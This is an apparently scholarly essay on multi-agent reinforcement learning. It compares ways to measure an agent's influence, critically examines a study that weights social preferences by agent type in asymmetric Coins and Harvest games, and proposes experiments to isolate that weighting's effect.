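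Eccles and colleagues used niceness to build a learning version of tit-for-tat. An "innovator" learns only from its own reward. "Imitators" learn from their own reward minus the squared difference between their recent niceness and the innovator's. If the innovator behaves badly, the imitators soon do the same, and the innovator's return falls. In a second version, the imitators matched a hand-written measure, such as the amount of waste cleared in Cleanup.

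In Coins, an innovator and an imitator earned more together than two selfish agents and took fewer of each other's coins. The pair did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, which trains a cooperative and a defecting policy in advance and switches between them. In Cleanup, one innovator and four imitators cleared far more waste than selfish agents did. When the innovator went to clean, several imitators joined it. Eccles and colleagues then continued training copies of the innovator together, without imitators, and the copies soon stopped contributing.

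In Harvest, the researchers recorded how far into the game the average apple was eaten, as a fraction of the game's length. Steady harvesting gives 0.5, and selfish agents scored 0.1 because they stripped the trees early. Groups with imitators also overharvested at first, then recovered as the niceness estimates improved. The hand-written measure worked better and faster in this game, as expected when the designer defines good behaviour.

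The learned measure identified harmful actions. Over 100 games of Coins, it gave an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin, −0.004 to taking one's own and 0.007 to taking none. A player loses 2 points when the other takes their coin, so −0.35 looks small, perhaps partly because the loss was already expected. The measure also gave negative scores to steps towards the other player's coin.

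Niceness compares an action with what the same agent usually does. If a gatekeeper shuts the gate every week, the neighbour expects 5 sacks and gets 5, so the niceness is zero. It is also zero for a gatekeeper who always opens the gate. If the estimates are accurate, an agent's niceness always averages zero over its own choices. The measure can rank a gatekeeper's actions, but it cannot show which of two gatekeepers has more influence.

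### Why niceness fails when agents differ

Eccles and colleagues state that their approach is "not applicable in asymmetric games", which are the games that matter most here. An imitator learns how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's own reward. To judge its own niceness, it applies the same estimates to its own actions, as though the two agents had traded places. This works only if both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's observations. A gatekeeper using this method would estimate its effect on the neighbour from the neighbour's effect on the gatekeeper, which may be close to zero.

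The formula does not require symmetry. A designer who can see the neighbour's rewards can estimate the gatekeeper's effect on them directly, and separately estimate the neighbour's effect on the gatekeeper. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* uses a measure closely related to niceness, called value influence, which compares an agent's expected return with a baseline that averages out the other agent's state and action.

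In *PIMAEX*, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of influence in one reward. One term rewards an agent for changing another's behaviour, a second rewards it for raising the other's expected return, and a third multiplies the change in behaviour by the reward the other agent receives. They tested each term separately with groups of four agents that could consume goods or work to raise everyone's production. The third term gave the highest total return, while the first led to the most exploration. These results come from three seeds in one small game, with influence passing only through messages.

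Multiplying influence by the other agent's reward does not reliably separate help from harm. The neighbour still harvests 5 sacks when the gate is shut, so a gatekeeper who opens the gate half the time would receive a reward of 0.53 × 5, or about 2.7, for shutting it. The reward for opening it is larger, at 5.3, but both are positive.

Two methods from 2026 account for whether an agent's influence helps the team. *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving, multiplies an agent's influence on another's next action by how much better that action is for the team than the other agent's average choice. Influence that leads to a worse action than usual therefore counts against the influencer. This measure still covers only effects that pass through the other agent's decisions, so it misses harm such as a dry field, which is a loss whatever the neighbour does next. *MAGIC* (2026) instead uses a learned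 model to simulate the next several steps twice, once with the action the agent took and once with a different one. It measures how far the teammates' future states diverge and rewards the difference only when the action was good for the team.

Both methods assume a team with a common goal. A social dilemma has no single team value to use, because what helps the gatekeeper may hurt everyone downstream. A designer could use the total of everyone's rewards, but that total could rise even when the neighbour loses, if the gatekeeper gains enough. A social weight is better based on the others' returns alone.

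### What an agent could do

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured capacity. Their "1-step adversarial power" is the amount by which one agent could reduce another's expected return by choosing the worst possible action for it once and then going back to normal. In the notation used for niceness, this is

power = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

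where the minimum is over all the actions the powerful agent could take. It is the niceness of the worst available action with the sign reversed. The gatekeeper who always opens the gate has a power of 10 − 5 = 5, although it has never cost the neighbour anything.

Li and Dennis found a case where a measure of exercised influence would have missed dangerous power that agents had but did not use. They adapted the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents fill pots with ingredients, so that the agents could share a nearby pot or use private ones farther away. In one version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion, with a penalty of 100,000 points. Agents trained only to do the task earned about 105 points, close to the maximum, so explosions were evidently not part of their normal play. Yet their average power over each other was roughly 140,000 in one direction and 242,000 in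 the other, with large differences between runs.

Li and Dennis tried to reduce the power instead of making its holder more considerate. They penalised each agent for situations in which the other had power over it. The agents' scores fell to about 94, and power fell to around 135 in each direction. Using two private pots yields eight soups instead of nine with the shared pot, but neither agent can then ruin the other's work. The game was fully cooperative, with both agents receiving the same reward.

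Adversarial power would be an odd basis for a social weight, because it would assign the heaviest weight to the kindest gatekeeper and none to the most harmful. A gatekeeper who shuts the gate every week has no adversarial power, because the neighbour's 5 sacks are already the worst outcome. Li and Dennis point out that an agent has zero power whenever all of its actions are equally bad for the other. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to guard against an agent departing from its normal behaviour.

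The spread between the best and the worst that an agent could do does not have this problem:

spread = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For the gatekeeper, this spread is 10 − 5 = 5, regardless of what the gatekeeper usually does. Fate control in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the same kind of spread, as is the loss that Borah's king could inflict on each peasant.

Whether a measure captures the influence an agent uses or the influence it could use can also depend on a detail of the code. Jaques and colleagues weight an agent's alternative actions by how likely it is to choose them, so a gatekeeper who always opens the gate has zero influence on behaviour. Kölle and colleagues compare the message an agent sent with all the messages it did not send, however unlikely those were. Applied to the gate, their comparison would give the same gatekeeper about 2.5 bits of influence.

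### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of capacity and uses no rewards at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what the agent later senses:

E = max I(S′; A)

Here I is mutual information, A is the action, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and the maximum is over every way of choosing actions. If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. An agent on an open grid that can stay put or step in four directions can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three squares, which gives about 1.6 bits, and if it is walled into a single square, its empowerment is zero.

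Taking the maximum makes this a measure of capacity, since an empowered agent need not do any of the things it could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the idea to a person working alongside a robot. It describes the action choices behind the maximum as a way to score a situation, not a prediction of what the person will do.

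Transfer empowerment applies the same idea to two agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the most information that one agent's action could carry about another's next action. The paper proposes it partly because the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues relies on mutual information, which can be high only if an agent keeps varying its actions, even after it has found one that works best. Transfer empowerment does not require this variation. In the gate example, it is 0.53 bits even if the gatekeeper never shuts the gate. This equals the earlier figure because opening the gate half the time happens to carry the most information.

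But transfer empowerment, like the influence reward, does not measure harm. If an open gate were worth 1,000 sacks to the neighbour instead of 10, the score would still be 0.53 as long as the neighbour's choices stayed the same. Van der Heiden and colleagues say that empowerment does not measure whether the other agent's reaction is good, and they rely on the task's reward for that. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses transfer empowerment over a player's senses to help design hostile video game characters.

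The table gives the scores of three gatekeepers on each measure.

| Measure | Always opens | Opens half the time | Always shuts | What a designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence reward | 0 | 0.53 bits | 0 | How likely each of the neighbour's actions is after each of the gatekeeper's |
| Niceness of the action taken | 0 | +2.5 or −2.5 sacks | 0 | The neighbour's rewards, and what the gatekeeper saw and did |
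| Adversarial power | 5 sacks | 2.5 sacks | 0 | The neighbour's rewards, including after actions the gatekeeper never takes |
| Spread | 5 sacks | 5 sacks | 5 sacks | The same as for adversarial power |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | How the neighbour would respond to every possible action |

Empowerment can be used to distinguish help from harm in another way, by measuring how much an agent can change another's options. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each controlled by one agent. An agent has more control over its pendulum's movement when the pendulum is upright. Whether an agent's strength restricted or helped the other depended on its objective. When both agents sought empowerment for themselves and one was much stronger, the stronger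 one tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When the right-hand agent instead sought empowerment for the left-hand one, the left-hand pendulum could get upright even where it was too weak to do so alone, and a stronger helper made this possible for still weaker partners.

These agents planned with a known model of the physics and did not learn. The helper also cared only about the other agent, so the experiment does not show how large a social weight should be. Shah and colleagues leave measuring influence over others with empowerment to future work, though their calculations already include the effect of each agent's actions on every other agent's future state. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, this effect was more than 700 times weaker between agents in the second-nearest distance band than between those in the nearest, so influence can depend far more on an agent's position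 than on its type.

### Which measure could set a social weight?

The spread in other agents' returns is the best candidate for measuring an agent's influence. Demir and colleagues set their social drive modifiers by hand, but they describe greater influence as the same action having a bigger effect, which the spread quantifies. The spread also includes influence on other agents' behaviour, but only where that changes their returns.

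A weight based on exercised influence could undermine itself. A gatekeeper that learned to keep the gate open would score zero, so its social weight would also fall to zero and it would lose its reason to keep the gate open. Once it began shutting the gate in some weeks, its score and weight would rise again. The spread stays the same throughout. Averaging the spread over many situations and fixing the weight before training is still safer, because an agent could reduce a weight that changed from moment to moment by staying away from the gate.

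If ten neighbours depend on the gate and each could lose 5 sacks, the total spread is 50 sacks and the average is 5. The total seems more suitable for a social weight, since the average would treat a gatekeeper with ten neighbours like one with a single neighbour. But inequity aversion already divides its penalties by the number of other agents, so the weight and the penalties have to be designed together. Li and Dennis faced a similar choice when several agents had power over one. They used the average and left open which rule is best. The returns also need a common unit, as the asymmetric version of Coins showed.

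Changing one action at a time can also miss much of an agent's influence. An agent in Harvest does its worst damage by stripping a patch over many steps, while a single greedy action followed by good behaviour may do the others little harm. Li and Dennis list longer departures as future work. A designer could instead compare whole policies by training the agent once to maximise the others' returns and once to minimise them, then taking the difference between those returns. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also defines influence over whole policies, as how much an agent can change the probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. That range would be convenient for a weight, but the measure also counts changes that matter to nobody.

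Influence is harder to measure when agents share it. If water has to pass through two gates and both are shut, neither gatekeeper can improve the harvest alone. Each has a spread of zero, although together they control the whole harvest. Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among its contributors, were designed for problems like this. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts them to actions during a game by averaging an agent's effect over the orders in which the agents could act.

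The greatest practical difficulty is estimating the effects of actions that an agent rarely or never takes. Eccles and colleagues found their estimates uninformative for actions that the innovator seldom chose, and had to discourage imitators from taking those actions. Li and Dennis relied on a simulator that they could reset to replay the same moment with a different action, and they started training games from random states so that the agents would also learn about unusual states. A simulator also lets the designer read everyone's rewards directly. Outside a simulator, the gatekeeper would have to shut the gate occasionally to discover how much harm it could do, or estimate that harm from a model of the channel.

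Whether an agent needs to know others' rewards also depends on whose influence sets the weight. A gatekeeper whose concern rises with its own influence has to know how the gate affects its neighbours' harvests, but a neighbour whose concern rises with the gatekeeper's influence needs only its own harvest records and a record of when the gate was open.

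## How does a social drive modifier work, and what happened when it was tested?

A designer sets the social drive modifier by hand, which avoids the difficulty of measuring influence. Demir and colleagues sorted agents into types, chose a modifier for each type and trained the agents in four asymmetric versions of Coins and Harvest. They presented the results in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and an appendix to the paper's extended version lists the modifiers. The modifier was one of three changes they made together to inequity aversion and social value orientation. Two of the changes address problems these preferences have when agents differ, and the third lets agents work with only local information.

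### A prisoner with a prior conviction

Under both preferences, a gap in rewards counts as a sign that somebody is behaving badly. Demir and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the column player has a prior conviction and serves five extra years whatever either player does. The payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
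|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

This is still a dilemma, since each player serves one year less by defecting. But in the top right cell, the column player defects against a cooperating partner and still serves two years more than the partner, so anyone who saw only the two numbers would think the column player was the victim.

Inequity aversion fails in the same way. The column player is always behind, by 5 years if both players make the same choice, by 2 if only the column player defects, and by 8 if only the row player does. Defecting therefore narrows the column player's gap by 3 years whatever the row player does, and aversion to being behind adds 3α to the one year that defecting already saves. The row player is always ahead, and aversion to being ahead makes cooperating its better choice once β is above one third. The preference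 therefore steers the players towards the outcome where the row player cooperates and the column player exploits it.

Demir and colleagues address this by rescaling each payoff to that player's own range, with 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. The row player's payoffs run from −3 to 0, so −1 becomes (−1 + 3)/3, or 0.67. The column player's run from −8 to −5, so −6 becomes (−6 + 8)/3, also 0.67.

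| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

After normalisation, the gap is 0 when both players do the same thing and 1 when one exploits the other. The normalised numbers enter only the social term, and each player's own payoff stays in years. A column player who exploits a cooperator therefore gets −5 − β, compared with −6 for cooperating, so cooperating is better if β is above 1. The same threshold applies to the row player. Against a defector, both players still do best by defecting, because they are averse to being behind and cooperating would let the other exploit them. If β is above 1, there are therefore two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

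The conviction does not change either player's influence, because one player's defection adds two years to the other's sentence with or without it. This game is therefore a reason to normalise rewards, but not to weight one player's social term more heavily.

### Comparing agents on their own scales

In Coins and Harvest, an agent has no payoff table from which to read its range. The normalised smoothed reward uses the agent's record instead:

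êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far)

The two harvesters who work at the same careful pace have smoothed rewards of 3 and 1 because one earns three times as much per apple. If their best smoothed rewards so far were 6 and 2, and their worst were zero, both now score 0.5, so the low earner is no longer penalized for the gap.

Normalisation also fixes a problem with social value orientation. In Coins, smoothed rewards can be negative, which makes the angle ambiguous. An agent with a smoothed reward of 1 whose partner has −1 gets an angle of −45°, and so does the partner, even though one may be exploiting the other. Normalised rewards are never negative, so the angle can't be negative either.

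The formula depends on the best and worst outcomes that an agent has experienced, which may be far from the best and worst possible. A downstream farmer who has never harvested more than 5 sacks gets the top score in a 5-sack week, even if the gatekeeper could have doubled the harvest. Normalisation can therefore hide harm done by an influential agent, just as it hides a harmless difference in pay. Random exploration during training should limit the problem by exposing agents to some better and worse outcomes. Demir and colleagues report that the ranges settled quickly.

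The method also has a theoretical drawback. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) object that its rewards depend on history, which breaks the stationarity of Markov games, the standard mathematical model of several agents acting over time. In a Markov game, the same actions in the same situation always have the same expected reward. With this method, the penalty for eating an apple can change depending on how well the agent did earlier. Ordinary inequity aversion has this problem too, as Xu and colleagues note, but the running highs and lows make rewards depend on a longer stretch of history. Xu and colleagues did not run the method, so their objection is to missing guarantees, not to a failure they observed.

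### The multiplier

The second change is the social drive modifier, φ. For inequity aversion, agent i's weights α and β become φᵢ · α and φᵢ · β. For social value orientation, w becomes φᵢ · w. A φ of 0 makes the agent selfish, and a φ of 1 leaves its weights unchanged.

Demir and colleagues give two reasons for letting φ differ between agents, but treat them as one. The first is that an agent should have a stronger social drive if it has more influence on the environment, which they describe as the "same action causing a bigger effect". The second is that agents with inherent advantages should meet a stricter standard. A comparison with progressive taxation supports both. But an agent can have an advantage without influence, like the farmer with the better soil, so only the second reason justifies a larger φ for that agent.

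In inequity aversion, φ multiplies both the penalty for being ahead, which reflects concern for those who have less, and the penalty for being behind. Demir and colleagues used α = 3 and β = 0.05 in Harvest, so a φ of 6 raises the weight on being behind to 18 and the weight on being ahead to 0.3. An agent with these weights has a mild reason to share when it is ahead and a very strong reason to pull others back when it is behind. It can do this with its beam, which removes a target for 25 steps, during which the target's smoothed reward fades to about 6 per cent of its earlier value. A larger φ therefore gives agents whose special power is a wider beam more incentive to fire at anyone who is doing better.

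This could still help the group, because Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to being behind can police overharvesters. But it differs from holding a powerful agent to a higher standard of concern. A modifier that multiplied only β, the penalty for being ahead, would follow the stated principle more closely. In Coins the two penalties are closer in size (α = 0.05 and β = 0.1), and the penalty for being ahead is larger.

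### Passing estimates along

Inequity aversion and social value orientation normally require every agent's smoothed reward at every step. The third change lets an agent rely on what it can learn from the agents it can see. Each agent stores an estimate of every other agent's normalised smoothed reward and the time of its last update. When agent A can see agent B, it copies B's current value. For an agent C that is out of sight, A copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see, along with that estimate's original time.

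If A meets B, who last saw C twelve steps ago, A learns how C was doing then. If another agent in view saw C only three steps ago, A uses that agent's estimate instead. In Harvest, where an agent sees an 11-by-11 window, the average age of these estimates fell quickly during training and stayed low. It was much lower under social value orientation than under inequity aversion.

This reduces what an agent has to know, but visible agents must still share their normalised rewards, and the method assumes they report them honestly. Mohamed and colleagues therefore class the method with those that need the agents' returns. In Coins, every agent can see the whole board, so it always has its partner's current value and the third change has no effect.

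### Four lopsided games

In two of the games the agents differ in what they earn, and in the other two they differ in what their actions do.

| Game | Agents | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One high-reward, one low-reward | A coin is worth 1.5 to one and 0.5 to the other. Losing a coin of their own colour costs them 3 and 1. |
| Coins, biased spawning | One standard, one spawn-biased | After the spawn-biased agent takes the other's coin, only its own coins appear for 25 steps. |
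| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five high-reward, five low-reward | An apple is worth 1.5 to one type and 0.5 to the other. |
| Harvest, wide beams | Five standard, five wide-zap | The wide-zap agents' beam covers a larger area. |

Demir and colleagues first checked that the games were still social dilemmas. They forced some agents to cooperate, either by barring them from taking the other player's coins or by barring them from zapping and from picking apples where few remained, and compared their returns with those of agents free to defect. Defectors earned more in all four games. In the two games with unequal actions, the agent types earned the same when nobody could defect, so the spawn-biased and wide-zap agents differ from the others in the damage they can do.

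The agents learned by independent deep Q-learning, in which each agent trains its own neural network to predict the return from each action and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Episodes lasted 500 steps in Coins and 1,000 in Harvest, and training ran for five million steps. Demir and colleagues compared five methods, running each ten times: selfish learning, the two ordinary preferences, and versions of those two with all three changes, which they call Fair&LocalIA and Fair&LocalSVO.

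In Coins, the researchers tracked returns and the share of collected coins that were the collector's own colour. In Harvest, they also counted hits and measured sustainability and peace. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples, so a low figure means the agents stripped the trees early. Peace is the average number of agents not currently removed by a beam, with a maximum of five for each type.

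### What the agents did

In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents took every coin and their average return settled at zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though less from the high-reward agent, and social value orientation barely improved on selfishness. With Fair&LocalIA, both agents learned faster and took only their own coins. Fair&LocalSVO also raised returns, and agents mostly took coins of their own colour.

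The older methods did more damage in Harvest with unequal rewards. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward agents. If the five high-reward agents have smoothed rewards of 3 and the five low-reward agents have 1, each low-reward agent loses (3/9) · 5 · 2, or about 3.3 points, at every step, while an apple brings it half a point. Eating would still narrow the gap, so standing still is a poor response even by the agent's own modified reward. The agents seem to have failed to learn this because the large penalty, which arrives almost regardless of what they do, hides the small benefit of an apple.

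Under social value orientation, the low-reward agents kept moving. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward agents, since knocking out a high earner brings a low earner closer to its 45° target. This inference is plausible, but the reported metrics can't confirm it because they count hits by type of shooter and time out of play by type of victim, not who hit whom. With Fair&LocalSVO, the difference between the types disappeared and harvesting became more sustainable. With Fair&LocalIA, both types harvested and zapping fell.

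When both agents were selfish, the spawn-biased agent earned less than the standard one, because each theft filled the board with the spawn-biased agent's coins for the standard agent to steal. Ordinary inequity aversion and ordinary SVO both helped somewhat. Fair&LocalIA reached full cooperation much faster than ordinary inequity aversion did, and Fair&LocalSVO was more cooperative than ordinary SVO.

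Selfish agents with wide zap beams knocked others out more effectively, and peace was low. Inequity aversion raised returns, peace and sustainability but widened the difference between the two types of agent. The Fair&Local methods had higher peace and brought the two types' returns close together.

The new version of each preference did better than the old one in every game. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Demir and colleagues show learning curves with 95 per cent confidence intervals but give no numerical final scores.

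The comparison also favours the new methods. Demir and colleagues searched for the best α, β and w for the ordinary preferences and confirmed that these values worked in the symmetric games. The new methods used the same values plus a φ for each type of agent. Demir and colleagues say in the published paper that they chose φ according to the environment and the degree of asymmetry, but they don't explain how they chose it in either version of the paper.

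### Does φ follow influence?

The table lists the modifiers from the appendix of the extended version alongside what each game implies about influence and reward. In each row, the agent named first has the larger φ.

| Game | Agents | φ, inequity aversion | φ, social value orientation | More influence on returns | Higher pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | High-reward, low-reward | 12, 4 | 6, 2 | Low-reward in points, equal in coins | High-reward |
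| Coins, biased spawning | Standard, spawn-biased | 13.5, 8 | 4.5, 1.5 | Spawn-biased, if its partner cooperates | Equal |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | High-reward, low-reward | 6, 4 | 1.5, 1 | Nearly equal | High-reward |
| Harvest, wide beams | Wide-zap, standard | 6, 4 | 1.5, 1 | Wide-zap | Equal |

Only the wide-zap agents clearly fit the principle that agents with more influence should have a larger φ. Their φ is 50% larger than the standard agents'.

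In Coins with unequal rewards, the low-reward agent's thefts cost its partner more points, yet the high-reward agent has three times the φ. Unit conversion explains this completely. Everything that happens to the high-reward agent is worth 1.5 times what it would be in ordinary Coins, including the loss of a coin, and everything that happens to the low-reward agent is worth half. Normalisation removes this difference from the social term and leaves it in the agent's own reward. If c is the agent's scale, r is what it would have earned in ordinary Coins and P is its normalised social penalty before φ, the agent maximises

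c · r − φ · P = c · (r − (φ/c) · P)

Multiplying a whole objective by c does not change which policy is best, so the strength of the social preference depends on φ/c. For inequity aversion, this ratio is 12/1.5 = 8 for the high-reward agent and 4/0.5 = 8 for the low-reward agent. For social value orientation, it is 4 for both. The two agents therefore have identical social preferences once their rewards are in the same unit, so the success of the Fair&Local methods in this game is evidence for giving different agents the same social weight in a common unit. Dividing each agent's rewards by the value of its coins and using one weight for both would have given them the same problem.

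The same calculation reverses the order of the modifiers in Harvest with unequal rewards, where φ/c is 6/1.5 = 4 for high-reward agents and 4/0.5 = 8 for low-reward ones. Measured in apples, the high earners therefore care half as much as the low earners. Influence doesn't account for this twofold difference either. An agent that deprives each of the other nine of one apple takes 8.5 points from the group if it is a high earner and 9.5 if it is a low earner, because a high earner has one fewer high earner among the other nine.

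Biased spawning is the hardest case to reconcile with the principle. When the spawn-biased agent takes a cooperative partner's coin, the partner loses 2 points, and none of its own coins appear for the next 25 steps. With at most one coin on the board and a regrowth rate of 0.1, the partner misses roughly one more coin as a result. When the standard agent takes a coin, its partner loses only the 2 points. So the spawn-biased agent's theft has the bigger effect, but it has the smaller φ under both preferences.

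Normalisation may explain part of this. Demir and colleagues found that the spawn-biased agent's smoothed reward had a wider range than its partner's. A loss of 2 points therefore moves the standard agent further down its own scale than it would move the spawn-biased agent. This means the spawn-biased agent creates a larger normalised gap when it steals, so it would need a smaller φ to receive the same penalty. But if a thief gains 1 point and its victim loses 2, normalisation alone would produce the ratio of 13.5 to 8 only if the spawn-biased agent's range were about seven and a half times as wide as its partner's, counting only the immediate effect of the theft.

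Another reading is that the larger φ goes to the agent that tends to have the advantage. This fits the high-reward agents, the wide-zap agents and, when both players are selfish, the standard agent facing a spawn-biased one. It also matches the second of Demir and colleagues' two reasons. However, the pattern was found after the fact in four pairs of numbers, and the advantage in the spawning game shifts from one agent to the other as cooperation increases. Given values such as 13.5, tuning probably influenced the choice at least as much as any principle did.

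### Which of the three changes did the work?

Demir and colleagues don't test the three changes one at a time in either the extended or the published version. Every comparison is between an ordinary preference and one with all three changes. The published version adds a link to the code but no ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributed). So there is no run with normalisation and a single φ for everybody, or with different φs and raw rewards.

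The claim that local information works as well as global information has the same gap. The local methods did at least as well as ordinary preferences with full information, but they also used normalisation and φ. A fair test would compare the same normalised, weighted method with full information and with only local information.

Even the overall size of φ is ambiguous, because a normalised gap can never exceed 1, while a raw gap can be several points. If two agents have the same 4-point range, normalising divides every gap between them by 4, and a φ of 4 restores exactly the penalty from ordinary inequity aversion. In Harvest, the agents without a special advantage have a φ of 4 under inequity aversion but only 1 under social value orientation, which compares rewards by their ratio and so does not shrink when everyone's range is the same. This is consistent with most of the 4 serving to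 undo the shrinking. The pattern isn't perfect, since the smaller φ in each Coins game is still above 1 under social value orientation.

Turning φ off would not be a clean test, because setting every φ to 1 would both remove the differences between agents and cut the social term to a fraction of its former strength. If cooperation then collapsed, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

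The four games help narrow down which components produced the gains. Local feedback has no effect in Coins, so normalisation and φ must account for the gains there, and with unequal rewards φ only corrected for the difference in the agents' reward units. In Harvest with wide beams, Demir and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two agent types' reward ranges, so normalisation treats both types much alike and is unlikely to have closed the gap between them by itself. The wide-beam game is therefore the best evidence that a larger φ for influential agents helps. But local feedback was also active there, and under inequity aversion the standard agents' social weights had changed too.

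In an experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, agents coped with unequal rewards without any φ. Two of five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 points and the others at 1. Each agent judged the others by a model of its own rewards, so an agent that valued apples at 1 counted everybody's apples at 1, and its comparisons left out the difference in rewards. Settings chosen for identical agents still worked. With inequity aversion, all five agents ate nearly the same number of apples and cleaned similar amounts, and the lowest reward any agent received was 224, compared with 117 when agents saw the others' true rewards.

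The improvement may not have come from ignoring the pay gap. The poorest agent's return also more than doubled in the original game, where every apple was worth the same. The better method also estimated each agent's future rewards, which the other method did not. And the agents who saw true rewards did not break down as Demir and colleagues' low earners did in Harvest.

### An experiment that would isolate φ

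A first test should use Harvest with wide beams, because the two agent types there differ in influence but not in reward. It should vary only φ and keep everything else fixed, including normalisation and the information each agent receives. With inequity aversion, one group could keep Demir and colleagues' values of 6 for wide-zap agents and 4 for standard ones, a second could give every agent 5, and a third could give 4 to wide-zap agents and 6 to standard ones. The average is 5 in all three groups, so they would differ only in how φ is distributed between the two types.

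If influence produces the benefit, the first group should do best and the third worst. If the first and third do equally well and both beat the second, the benefit comes from variety, which would fit McKee and colleagues' finding that mixed groups outperformed uniformly altruistic ones in Cleanup. If all three perform alike, the original improvement came from normalisation, local feedback or a heavier social term for everyone. Tuning φ afresh for each group, with equal effort, would guard against the chance that 5 is a bad setting for all of them.

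Varying the beam's width would show whether the best ratio between the modifiers rises with influence. A designer could measure influence before training as the spread in other agents' returns, then check whether it predicts the best ratio. Repeating the test with a φ that multiplies only β would separate the effect of concern for agents who are behind from the effect of resentment toward agents who are ahead.

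A further version could separate influence from reward by making apples worth 0.5 to the wide-zap agents and 1.5 to the standard agents. A φ based on influence would then be larger for the wide-zap agents, while one based on advantage would be larger for the standard agents. Dividing each agent's φ by the value of its apples would put the modifiers in a common unit. Without this step, the result would again mostly reflect unit conversion.

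Mohamed and colleagues used two safeguards worth copying. They chose their settings on a few random seeds and then trained from scratch on eight others, to avoid mistaking lucky tuning for a real effect. They also ran a control that rescaled an agent's own reward without using information about other agents, which tests whether a gain comes from the social term.

Testing every combination of the three changes would take more computing. Each change can be on or off, which gives eight combinations in Harvest and four in Coins, where local feedback makes no difference. With two preferences and two versions of each game, that makes 48 settings, or 480 training runs at ten runs each. Demir and colleagues built their games on Melting Pot, a widely used collection of multi-agent environments. Guo and colleagues report that training is at least 50 times faster in their newer suite, which includes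 both Coins and Harvest, but someone would first have to add the lopsided agents to it.

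## Does a more influential agent need a stronger social preference?

Until someone runs that experiment, game theory is the best guide. Under the additive preference, in which an agent adds a fraction of the others' rewards to its own, the theory conflicts with the idea behind φ. When two agents face the same temptation, the one that would do more harm needs the smaller social weight. A multiplier can still help, mainly where the social term doesn't reflect the size of a harm or where agents often make mistakes.

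### How much concern stops a harmful act?

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give each player a share of social welfare, which is the sum of everybody's payoffs. Player i then maximises

pᵢ + k · (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where pᵢ is the player's own payoff. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest k at which an outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own action.

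To find this number, Apt and Schäfer take each way in which a player could profit by departing from the best outcome and calculate its appeal factor:

appeal factor = the player's gain / the resulting loss in social welfare

They prove that a departure stops being attractive once k reaches its appeal factor. The selfishness level is therefore the largest appeal factor among profitable departures. If several outcomes tie for the highest welfare, the one that needs the smallest k determines the level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and the other player loses 3, so welfare falls by 2 and the appeal factor is 1/2.

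Social welfare includes the player's own payoff, whereas a social weight usually applies only to the rewards of others. If g is the agent's gain, h is the harm to the others and s is the weight on their reward, the agent holds back when s · h is at least g. The weight it needs is

s = g / h = k / (1 + k)

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives 1/3. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) presents the same ratio in general form as (T − R)/(R − S), the defector's gain divided by the victim's loss. Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator, and S for being exploited.

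### Two agents with the same temptation

Neither paper compares agents whose influence differs, but we can do so with simple arithmetic. Suppose agent A can gain 1 unit of reward by reducing its partner's reward by 2, and agent B can gain 1 unit by reducing its partner's reward by 4.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the agent | 1 | 1 |
| Loss to the partner | 2 | 4 |
| Loss in social welfare | 1 | 3 |
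| Weight needed on social welfare | 1 | 1/3 |
| Weight needed on the partner's reward | 1/2 | 1/4 |

B does twice as much harm as A, so it needs only half the weight on its partner's reward to hold back. The social term is the weight multiplied by the harm, so it already accounts for B's greater influence, and a modifier that doubled B's weight would count that influence twice. If both agents have a weight of 1/2, A is indifferent between harming its partner and holding back, while B would lose 1 by doing the harm, once the social term is included. A designer who wants one weight for all agents has to make it large enough for A, which is more than enough for B.

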